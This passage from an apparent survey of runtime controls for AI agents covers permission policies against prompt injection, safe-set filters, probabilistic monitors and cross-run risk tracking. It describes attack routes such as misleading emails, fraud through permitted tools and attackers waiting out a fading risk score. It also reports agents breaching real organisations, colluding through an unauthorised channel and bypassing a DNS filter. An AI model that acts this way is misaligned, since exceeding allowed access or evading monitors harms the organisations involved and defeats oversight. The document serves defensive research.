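A logic solver checks that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused, so an email that misleads the model cannot add a permission unnoticed. Any wider policy needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

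Sapien lets a policy refer to the results of earlier calls. For "pay the Harrow Paper bill", the policy could allow one payment to Harrow Paper, for the amount on the invoice list, only after the agent has read that list. The monitor would refuse a payment before the agent read the list, to another supplier, or for a different amount. It would also refuse a second payment, because the permitted sequence contains only one.

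*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks where an argument came from. Its sample banking policy grants a permission that covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The monitor refuses the payment if the recipient's details appear only in untrusted text, such as the body of an email, but can allow it if they also appear in the user's request or a trusted record. This check depends on correct trust labels. If a thief has already changed the supplier register and the policy treats the register as trusted, the money goes to the thief.

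### Security gained and tasks lost

The table gives results for three of these systems. The AgentDojo tests use the same simulated bank and office as Zhang's, along with travel and messaging services. Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

| System and test | Attacks without a policy | Attacks with the policy | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% succeeded | 1.0% succeeded | None, according to its developers |
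| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% succeeded | 5.1% succeeded | 3.1 percentage points |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% succeeded | 0% succeeded | 7.2 percentage points |
| Sapien, AgentDojo, four models | 100% possible | 5–7% possible | 1–5 of 97 tasks |
| Sapien, Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% possible | 35% possible | Within 4% of the unrestricted agent |

Researchers tested Progent and AgentCap by planting malicious instructions and counting how often the agent carried them out. But an agent may ignore such instructions even without the policy. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is harsher, and it isolates the policy's effect. On Toolathlon, they chose goals that used the same tools as the user's task. A simple list of permitted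 tools blocked 32% of those attacks, and Sapien blocked 65%.

Suresh and Gao dispute that Progent leaves an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks intact. When they ran it on AgentDojo, the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AgentCap and about 81% without protection. They say that Progent's policies often permit only argument values that the model could predict from the task, and so block legitimate calls. They are promoting a rival system and ran each test once. But Tiffany and colleagues describe the same problem in Sapien, where a policy was written for "London Luxury Hotel" but the name in the database was "London Luxury".

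AgentCap's losses may understate what a firm would face. Suresh and Gao had the benchmark's descriptions of the user tasks when they wrote its policies by hand, but a firm does not know every task its staff will request. *ActGov* (2026) reports that an unprotected agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks in one benchmark. The agent completed 60% with a policy learned from other tasks in that benchmark, and 10% with a policy learned from AgentDojo. Zhang's rule list let more attacks through when the model changed, whereas an allowed region in unfamiliar conditions blocks legitimate work. Blocking legitimate work is safer only while people keep the protection on. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field tests that overly narrow policies lead developers to disable protection entirely.

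Restrictions sometimes help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks on arguments and database records that raised task success because they stopped the agent from corrupting records in ways it could not repair.

A language model that chooses the policy can also be a weak point. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), attackers who adapted to the defence got past model-chosen policies in about 10% of banking scenarios, but never in the other three settings.

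### When a permitted tool serves a harmful purpose

Many of the attacks that get past an allowlist use the same tools as the user's task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested 609 combinations of a task and an attack, assuming that the attacker fully controlled the model. Eighteen attacks got through, and in 14 of them the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate one. For example, the user's task and the attack might both involve changing a scheduled payment.

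Tighter conditions on arguments catch some of these cases, but they help little when the harm is in the content. In one Toolathlon task, the agent summarizes interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into a "strong hire". The policy has to let the agent write the summary, but the policy's author can't specify the correct text in advance. Sapien can use a second language model to check whether a text matches its source, but an attacker may fool that model too.

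Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as when an attacker persuades an agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. The office agent has a similar weakness. If Harrow Paper sends a bill for paper it never delivered, the payment satisfies every condition in the policy.

### Why a command's text does not settle its effect

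The arguments of a call such as "pay £480 to Harrow Paper" show its effect, but those of a call that runs a program may not. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide correctly from a program's text, for every program, whether it has such a property.

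"Sends the salary file to an outsider" is a property of this kind. Suppose a monitor could always detect it. For any program $P$, we can write a new program that first runs $P$ without access to files or the network, and then sends the salary file to an outsider if $P$ finishes. The new program leaks the file exactly when $P$ finishes. We could therefore use the monitor to determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

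The theorem rules out a monitor that is right about every program, but a monitor can still be right about every program it allows if it refuses whatever it cannot analyse. Such a monitor will also refuse some safe programs. Tiffany and colleagues made a similar choice in the Toolathlon tests. They removed the tool that runs arbitrary Python code from all the agents they compared, which affected a handful of tasks, and they required Sapien's policies to specify which terminal commands the agent could use.

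A sandbox acts when the program tries to open a file or make a connection, so it does not have to predict the program's behaviour. This avoids the problem in Rice's theorem, but only for effects that the sandbox can recognise. If a program is allowed to read the salary file and contact the mail server, a sandbox that checks only files and destinations will let it email the salaries.

### Allowed steps that add up to harm

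Harm can also build up over several calls, each of which the policy permits. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the data to a working file, and sends a message. Each step is a normal part of the task, but the message includes the customers' raw data.

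They collected 357 runs of an agent on 40 tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of the runs, 38 of which contained a violation. A language model that judged each step separately detected 53% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38% of the safe runs. When it could also see the three most recent actions, it detected 58%, but its false alarm rate rose to 47%. A monitor that tracked accumulated risk did much better.

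These figures probably exaggerate how often harm occurred. The labelling system judged the runs mostly by which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, and it could not check whether an email contained private data. It labelled all 100 runs in the research and communication category as violations. The successful monitor also had an advantage, because the labels came from the same kind of risk tracking that it used.

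An allowlist can prevent some harmful sequences by refusing to grant certain permissions together. AgentCap can stop an agent from holding both access to sensitive data and permission to contact outsiders in the same session. This also blocks some harmless messages, as does the ban on outside email once the agent has opened the salary file. Before deployment, a program checks every pair of permissions. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and found no allowed pair that would let the agent both read sensitive data and send it out. It also found that the rules about deleting a customer contradicted each other, so no agent could have deleted one.

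### Authority granted and authority used

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that developers have no real alternative to enforcing permissions outside the model. Developers made chatbots safer by training them to refuse requests for harmful text, and Li and Zhao accept that this can work because the harm is in the words. But a command to delete a user's account is harmful only if nobody with the right to authorise the deletion has done so.

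They write $\text{auth}(a)$ for the authority that an action $a$ uses, and $A$ for the authority that the user granted. An action exceeds its authority when

$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

An action is aligned, in their terms, if it accomplishes what the user intended, stays within $A$, and does not follow an attacker's instructions. Tests that record only whether a model refused or complied cannot show whether an action stayed within $A$. If one agent finds a document by searching a single folder and another finds it by searching the whole account, these tests count both as successes.

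One of Li and Zhao's two testable claims is that safety training can make an agent less safe. They cite a model that was trained to resist planted instructions but still carried out harmful ones 78% of the time. For example, it deleted an account for a supposed test, which the original model had refused to do. This shows that such training can backfire, but not how often it does.

They also claim that no training can teach a model to stay within its authority, because the text that the model receives contains neither the user's intent nor $A$. They report that even leading models with no special defensive training kept to the least authority necessary in fewer than 15% of requests. Part of the reason is that broad tools tend to need fewer arguments, which makes them easier to call.

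But developers can put $A$ into the text. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations where a call would break a policy. Without the policy, the agent made the forbidden call in over 98% of cases. With the policy in its instructions, the rate fell to about 15% in familiar domains and 13% in new ones. A separate model trained to judge proposed calls reduced both rates to about 8%.

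Training can also help. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) compared a model before and after training, with the same written rules each time. Training raised the share of tasks the model completed safely by 34 percentage points, and also raised ordinary task success. The trained model still needed written rules when it worked with unfamiliar interfaces, and according to the paper, training cannot provide the guarantees of a permission gate.

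The second claim is therefore too strong. An outside monitor also needs a written version of $A$, and a developer who has written one can show it to the model. The monitor's advantage is that it enforces the policy even when the model misreads or ignores it, which matters because of the remaining 13–15% of violations. If nobody can write $A$ down, an outside monitor has no advantage over the model. Li and Zhao list this first among their open problems.

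### Permitted changes to the world

An allowed region can also be a list of permitted effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase on the way, and nobody can list everything that it should leave intact. In *Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting* (2018), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed listing the changes that the robot may cause and penalising all others.

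The agent keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is. If it knocks over a vase, probability moves from "vase" to "shards". Unless that change is on the list of allowed changes, the agent loses reward in proportion to the probability that moved. Each entry on the list applies in one direction, so the list can permit repairing a broken vase without permitting breaking one. The penalty does not block any action, so a large enough reward could still outweigh it.

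Turner also described a version for embeddings. If an object moves from point $z_1$ to point $z_2$, the penalty depends on the most similar change in the list $W$:

$$\min_{(u,v)\in W}\,\big[\,d(z_1,u)+d(z_2,v)\,\big]$$

Here $d$ is distance, and $u$ and $v$ are the start and end of a permitted change. He tested the simpler version in 100 small simulated rooms. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the list completed every room without breaking anything, as long as its simulated sensors were reasonably accurate.

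The most serious objection, which Turner raised himself, is that such an agent may try to stop people from causing unlisted changes, a problem he called "clinginess". Someone suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that people react to what an agent does, so the agent could still be penalised for their behaviour and have a reason to control them.

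Another commenter doubted that the list could generalise sensibly. Permission to paint a red tile blue should probably extend to other colours, but permission to turn a red traffic light green should not extend to turning green lights red. Turner agreed that he did not see how to solve this.

The method would also be a poor fit for the office agent. Turner admitted that it could not represent changes to information, so it would not penalize wiping a hard drive with a magnet, because the drive would still be a drive. Nearly everything the office agent changes is information, including the supplier register.

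### Agents that went outside their scope

When an agent does something its operator did not want, either the allowed region included the action or the monitor failed to enforce the boundary. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that could not find what it was searching for, so it looked up the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. If the agent had general permission to send email, its region was too wide for a search task.

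In a more serious case, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). This suggests that the allowed region was set wrongly, because the test settings left real systems within the agents' reach.

That same month, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so their communication was a failure of enforcement.

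In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This too was a failure of enforcement. The filter was meant to keep the agent from reaching outside sites, so a shorter list of permitted sites would not have stopped the agent.

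## Allowed states: keeping a system where it can still avoid harm

Actions that are each permitted can still add up to harm, because a list of permitted actions doesn't account for where they lead. A monitor can instead check the state each action would produce and keep the agent inside a region of allowed states. The boundary of that region is hard to place, because by the time a state is visibly harmful, it is usually too late to act. Control engineers, who design autopilots and robot arms, have studied this problem for decades, and researchers have begun to apply their methods to AI agents.

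### Too late to brake

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$ metres per second every second. With full braking, it needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. At 20 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the wall is 20 metres away, the car has not hit anything yet, but a crash is certain. Even with full braking, it will reach the wall at about 14 m/s.

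The failure set contains the states in which harm has happened, such as the car touching the wall. The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system out of the failure set permanently. The car 20 metres from the wall is in neither set. A monitor that checked only for contact would raise no alarm until the crash. A fixed minimum distance doesn't solve this, because 10 metres is far too short at 20 m/s and needlessly long at 1 m/s, when the car can stop within 10 centimetres.

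The same problem arises without vehicles. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies control theory to AI systems that interact with people, gives the example of an assistant that should specify a microwave-safe bowl in advance. Suppose the office agent's firm has £6,000 in the bank on Wednesday, expects no income that week, and owes £5,000 in wages on Friday. If the agent spends £2,000 on furniture that the shop won't take back, the balance is still positive and the firm hasn't missed a payment, but it can no longer pay its staff in full.

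### The best achievable margin

To find the safe set, engineers first define a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far state $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has happened. For the car, it is the distance to the wall. The safety value function is the best achievable smallest margin:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a way of choosing actions), and $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. Starting from state $s$, the best policy keeps the smallest margin as large as possible, and $V(s)$ is that smallest margin. The safe set is all states where $V(s) \ge 0$. If the car is $d$ metres from the wall, then $V = d - v^2/(2b)$. At 20 metres this is 20 − 40 = −20, so the car would need 20 more metres to stop.

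*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent built on a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its cart holds seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99, for a total of $469.89. The user's limit is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts, so the safety value is $50 minus the lowest total the agent can still reach. At the start, the agent can remove the five most expensive items and keep the other two for $31.46, so the safety value is +$18.54.

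| Removal | Item removed | Cart total | Lowest reachable total | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $469.89 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

The agent leaves the safe set at its third removal. It then has two removals left, and even if it uses them on the two most expensive items, the cart will still cost $50.99. Monitoring the cart total would not reveal this, because the total falls at every step. Removing any of the other four items instead would have kept the agent in the safe set.

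The $14.47 item is safe to remove in some states of the cart but leads to failure in others. Pandya and colleagues' system removed it first, while the $23.95 item was still in the cart, and finished at $40.94. A list of permitted removals could not have distinguished the safe case from the unsafe one, because the action is the same in both.

### Filters and barrier functions

A safety filter uses the value function to correct an agent while it works. Its monitor estimates what the safety value would be after the agent's proposed action. Its fallback is a policy whose only goal is safety, such as full braking. Its switching rule allows the agent's action if the estimated value is positive and otherwise substitutes the fallback's action. In the shopping example, the filter would allow the first two removals and replace the third.

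Most monitors for AI agents only block actions. That works for a payment, but a car keeps moving when a monitor blocks its steering command. A filter based on the exact value function is as permissive as a safe filter can be, because it intervenes only when the proposed action would leave the system no way to avoid harm.

Calculating $V$ exactly is often too hard, so engineers may write a barrier function instead. This is a formula $h(s)$ that is zero or positive throughout some allowed region. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that use barrier functions to adjust a model's commands before a machine carries them out. For a system that acts in separate steps, the filter requires

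$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. After $t$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\alpha)^t h(s_0)$, so if it starts at or above zero, it can never become negative.

Suppose the car is 100 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the filter checks it every half-second. With $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, $h$ starts at 60. If the car keeps its speed, it covers 10 metres by the next check, and $h$ falls to 50. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the filter requires at least 54, so it makes the car slow down immediately. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it requires only 48 and lets the car continue. With $\alpha = 1$, the car could hold its speed for six steps and would then have to brake fully. A small $\alpha$ therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, which leaves room for error if, for example, the road is wet.

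The condition guarantees safety only if at least one available action satisfies it in every state in the region. Distance to the wall alone would fail as a barrier function, because a car one metre away and approaching at 20 m/s has a positive distance but cannot stop in time. Whoever writes $h$ needs to know how the system behaves, and a conservative formula may cover only part of the safe set and rule out some harmless actions.

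### Which unforeseen harms a state monitor catches

A region of allowed states can catch harm that nobody listed because it is defined by outcomes rather than causes. A filter that keeps enough money in the firm's account to cover Friday's wages will block any payment that would leave too little, such as a mistyped invoice, an unwanted annual subscription or a large transfer to a thief, even if its author foresaw none of these.

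But the filter misses harm that does not show up in the variables it measures. Emailing the salary file to a stranger leaves the balance unchanged. The fraudulent change to Harrow Paper's bank details is harder to catch, because the payment reduces the balance by exactly the £480 that the firm expected to pay. To catch it, the firm would need another variable, such as whether someone has confirmed each supplier's account by telephone. Somebody has to think of that variable, so a state monitor also depends on a list, in this case a list of variables. It can be much shorter than a list of harmful actions, because many actions affect the same variable.

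### Where driverless cars may drive

Driverless taxis already operate within a region of allowed states. Engineers call it the operational design domain, meaning the conditions a company has designed its cars to drive in, including the roads, speeds, weather and time of day.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software could recognise standing water and slow down, but on faster roads it could still let the car drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

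The narrower region protected passengers before Waymo had fixed the software. A car doesn't have to handle floodwater correctly if it stays off flood-prone roads during heavy rain, and the company can measure both rainfall and location. But the restriction also meant lost service, and Waymo had still not resumed operations in San Antonio when IBTimes UK reported on the recall.

Other boundaries are harder to detect. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that an earlier recall followed incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones.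 A map can exclude a flood-prone road for a whole storm, but it may not show a lane that a crew closed an hour ago, so the car has to recognise signs, cones or an officer's gestures to detect that it is leaving the permitted region.

The fallback also has to be safe, and stopping, the obvious choice for a car, isn't always. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK. An office agent can usually stop and call a person without harm, but if it has cancelled the firm's old insurance and not yet bought the new policy, stopping leaves the firm uninsured.

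### The cost of calculating a safe set

To calculate a safe set, a developer needs a model or simulator that predicts what each action will do. Developers can use physics to build one for a braking car, but they mostly have to guess at the consequences of sending an email.

The standard numerical method divides each state variable into $N$ values and calculates $V$ for every combination. It works backwards from failure, with the equation

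$$V(s) = \max_a \min\{\ell(s'),\, V(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the state after action $a$. With $d$ variables, the grid has $N^d$ cells. At 100 values each, a car's position and heading take three variables and a million cells. Six variables take $10^{12}$ cells, and ten take $10^{20}$. At a billion cells per second, one pass over the last grid would take about 3,000 years. (This is a cost in computing time, separate from the effect of many dimensions on distance.)

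Keeping only a few facts can shrink the problem. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reduces an agent's whole transcript to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether an irreversible call has run. Ten such facts give at most 1,024 states, and twenty give about a million. But the method assumes the next state depends only on these facts and the next action. If an important fact is missing, this assumption fails, and the calculated safe set may include dangerous states.

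Another option is to predict one step at a time. In *SafeMCP* (2026), a learned model predicts the state after each tool call and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state, the system hides any tools that the model predicts would lead to an unsafe state, and the agent can still use the rest. This method needs no grid, but its protection depends on how accurate the predictions are.

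*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of robots and driverless cars should prove that the chance of failure is below a threshold, such as the one in a billion per flight hour used for aircraft, rather than try to prove safety in every possible situation. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables, and methods that cover them all tend to be slow and overcautious.

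### ReGuard and the limits of a learned safe set

Pandya and colleagues' system, ReGuard, learns an approximate value function instead of calculating one on a grid. They trained a language model with about a billion parameters by letting it try actions in a simulator and learn from the resulting margins. The model takes a text description of the situation and estimates the safety value of each possible action. The monitor and the fallback both use these estimates, and the fallback takes the action with the highest value.

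This makes very large state spaces manageable. In the driving test, ReGuard represents each description with 370 × 1,024 numbers, or about 379,000. Even a grid with two values per number would have $2^{379{,}000}$ cells.

In that test, a simulated car moves among obstacles at a constant speed, and the system being tested steers it left, right or straight ahead.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
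|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text alone | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a filter that had the car's exact position. It also did far better than much larger general models, but those models are now old and GPT-5 was using its lowest reasoning setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

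ReGuard's monitor was much weaker than its driving. The monitor correctly labeled as safe 99% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback could recover, but it labeled as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. As an alarm, it therefore has a coverage of 56% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The 56% is a true-negative rate because Pandya and colleagues count "safe" as the positive answer. They conclude that the monitor overestimates what the fallback can do. A better driver might have recovered from some of the actions the monitor missed, but ReGuard has to rely on its own fallback.

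The training method may contribute to this error. To make learning stable, Pandya and colleagues replaced the exact equation with a discounted one:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\{\ell(s'),\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The extra weight on the next margin can only raise the estimate. If the next margin is 10 metres but the car will then inevitably overshoot by 2 metres, the exact value is −2. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4, so the monitor would allow an action that makes a crash certain. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this bias. Pandya and colleagues do not say how much it affected their results.

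In tests as a filter for three other driving agents, ReGuard also gave each a higher success rate than any rival guardrail did. One rival was trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, and the agents reached their goals no more often than before. Adding a separately trained fallback did not help much, because the alarm came one step before the crash, when it was often too late to steer away.

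In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver. Successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but Pandya and colleagues had supplied the correct steering direction, so the test showed only whether ReGuard could phrase the advice persuasively.

The shopping test is too small to support firm conclusions, because it has only eight starting carts and each one changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. ReGuard met the budget from seven of the eight, or 87.5%. GPT-4o also met it from seven without any special training, and three small Llama models each met it from four or five.

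If the exact value function is positive and the model of the world is correct, a safe course of action exists. ReGuard learns its value function, so a positive estimate makes this likely but does not prove it, and nobody knows in which states the estimate is wrong. Testing can only put a statistical limit on how often the system fails. If it completes $n$ independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support a rate below 0.3%, and showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion failure-free hours. These limits apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

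ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports when harm has occurred, which many office tasks lack. Its definition of safety is fixed during training, so a firm that wants to protect a different variable can't simply add it to a list.

### Estimating the chance of harm

An agent in a safe set can still avoid harm if it acts as well as it can, but it may be unlikely to do so. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates what the agent will probably do. In the paper's main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor tracks whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

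ProbGuard treats each combination of facts as a state and counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. For example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 times, a probability of about 17%. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses this model to calculate the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's instructions or halts the agent.

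| Response in household tests | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |

Warning the agent at 0.9 gave better results on both measures than halting it at 0.5. Halting at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten.

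The results for a self-driving system look better in the paper's summary than in its details. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven test scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But that longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also flagged every safe scenario. It flagged 75% of them at 0.5 and none at 0.3. At 0.3, however, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, and one of those came only a hundredth of a second before, too late for a driver or a planning program to act.

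ProbGuard's developers used 30 recorded runs per scenario. They calculated that even the weaker of two statistical guarantees would require between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving domain to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. More runs would not help if the chosen facts left out something important, because the guarantee takes those facts as given.

The monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori built for office and programming tasks also uses a Markov chain. It records the most sensitive data the agent has read (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels), and how reversible its actions are (three levels). Twelve hand-written rules sort these 60 combinations into five levels of risk, from "safe" to "violated". In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% for an agent at the "mild" level and 96.9% at the "elevated"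 level. In system administration and debugging, it stayed below 5%.

An agent that has read customer records is still inside the safe set because it can still decide not to email them, even though Dhodapkar and Pishori call the most dangerous of these states "points of no return". The percentages describe how this agent behaved in these tasks, and another agent might behave differently. Their finding that every agent eventually commits a violation comes from the design of their model, which has no state for finishing a task, so a run can end only in a violation. They acknowledge that real agents stop.

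On the 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. However, it also received each task's category, which alone would have worked about as well. Across all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling task before the agent acted would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The test therefore does not show that tracking the agent's state improved detection.

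### Carrying risk from one run to the next

Monitors often keep nothing from one run to the next, even when the agent keeps its files and notes. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is dangerous when an agent works through many tasks unattended. In the supplier fraud, the agent might change the bank details in one run and pay the usual bill in another run three days later. If the monitor receives the same information about the second run as it would about an honest payment, it will flag both equally often, however sophisticated it is, so it needs evidence from the first run to tell them apart.

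Small chances of failure can also add up. If a defence works 95% of the time in each run and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 14 runs is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$$

Wu and colleagues measured a slower rise in attack success than this kind of calculation predicts. With an ordinary defence, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-run sequences and in 6.2% of both ten-run and twenty-run sequences. If failures were independent, the five-run rate would imply about 11% over twenty runs. Independence is therefore a poor assumption here, perhaps because a defence that resists an attack once tends to resist it again.

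A simple remedy is to carry a risk score forward and let it fade. If $r_i$ is the risk observed in run $i$ and $\gamma$ is the share of the old score that remains, the new score is

$$R_i = \max(r_i,\, \gamma R_{i-1})$$

Wu and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.7$ and blocked risky actions while the score was at least 0.5. After an incident scored at 0.8, the score fell to 0.56 after one quiet run and 0.39 after two. Attackers who waited one run never succeeded, but those who waited two succeeded 97% of the time. An attacker needs to wait only a fixed number of runs, however long the agent keeps working.

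The LoopHarness system stops the score from fading once a program has confirmed certain violations, such as tampering with the agent's memory. The attacker's success rate then stayed at zero, even after waiting for one, two or four quiet runs. Across five kinds of attack that spread evidence beyond what a single-run monitor usually covers, the full system reduced the success rate from 88–98% to 0.1%. The agent still completed 97% of the ordinary tasks used for comparison. These attacks targeted exactly the evidence that LoopHarness retains and its competitors lack, so the figures do not show how it would perform against other kinds of attack.

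Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on damage that does not grow with the number of runs. Let $B$ be the number of suspicious irreversible actions after which the system halts, $m$ the most irreversible actions possible in a run, and $\delta$ the minimum chance that a reviewing model catches a bad run that the fixed checks miss. The expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is then at most

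$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta}$$

With $B = 3$, $m = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the limit is eight. A firm can choose $B$ and $m$, but it has to estimate $\delta$. If the reviewing model catches only one such run in a hundred, the limit rises to 204.

If a risk score never fades, a single alarm can restrict the agent indefinitely. In a test of this situation, LoopHarness never let the agent complete its full sequence of ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest letting an authorised person clear a specific alarm, but the version they tested doesn't support this.

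## Learning the region of normal behaviour from safe examples

To keep an agent's state inside a safe region, a firm has to decide which variables matter. It can avoid part of this work by collecting examples of safe behaviour and letting an algorithm find the region they occupy. A monitor built this way is called a one-class detector because it learns only from safe examples. It flags whatever differs from them.

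To build a one-class detector, the developer collects records of safe behaviour, turns each record into numbers, fits a region around them, and sets a threshold for how far outside the region a case may lie. The detector then flags every new case beyond the threshold. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. For example, if the records include an undetected fraud, the region will include it as well, and if the numbers leave out the recipient's account, no region can separate an honest payment from a theft that differs only in that account.

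### Profiles of users and programs

In 1987, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed that a security system should keep a statistical profile of each user, covering such things as how often they log in and how much output they produce. She assumed that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally. One of her models needs only the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of past values, and flags a new value $x$ when

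$$|x - \mu| > d\,\sigma$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/d^2$ of normal values lie more than $d$ standard deviations from the mean, whatever their distribution. If Harrow Paper's bills average £480 with a standard deviation of £60, and $d = 4$, the system flags bills below £240 or above £720, and at most one normal bill in sixteen will fall outside that range. The system would not flag a thief's bill for £480. Denning left open whether such a system could tell intrusions from anomalies with other causes.

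Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. A Unix program makes system calls to have the operating system open a file, read data and so on. The researchers recorded which calls occurred close together while a program ran normally, and treated other combinations as signs of an intrusion. In early experiments, this method detected several common attacks on sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which prints files.

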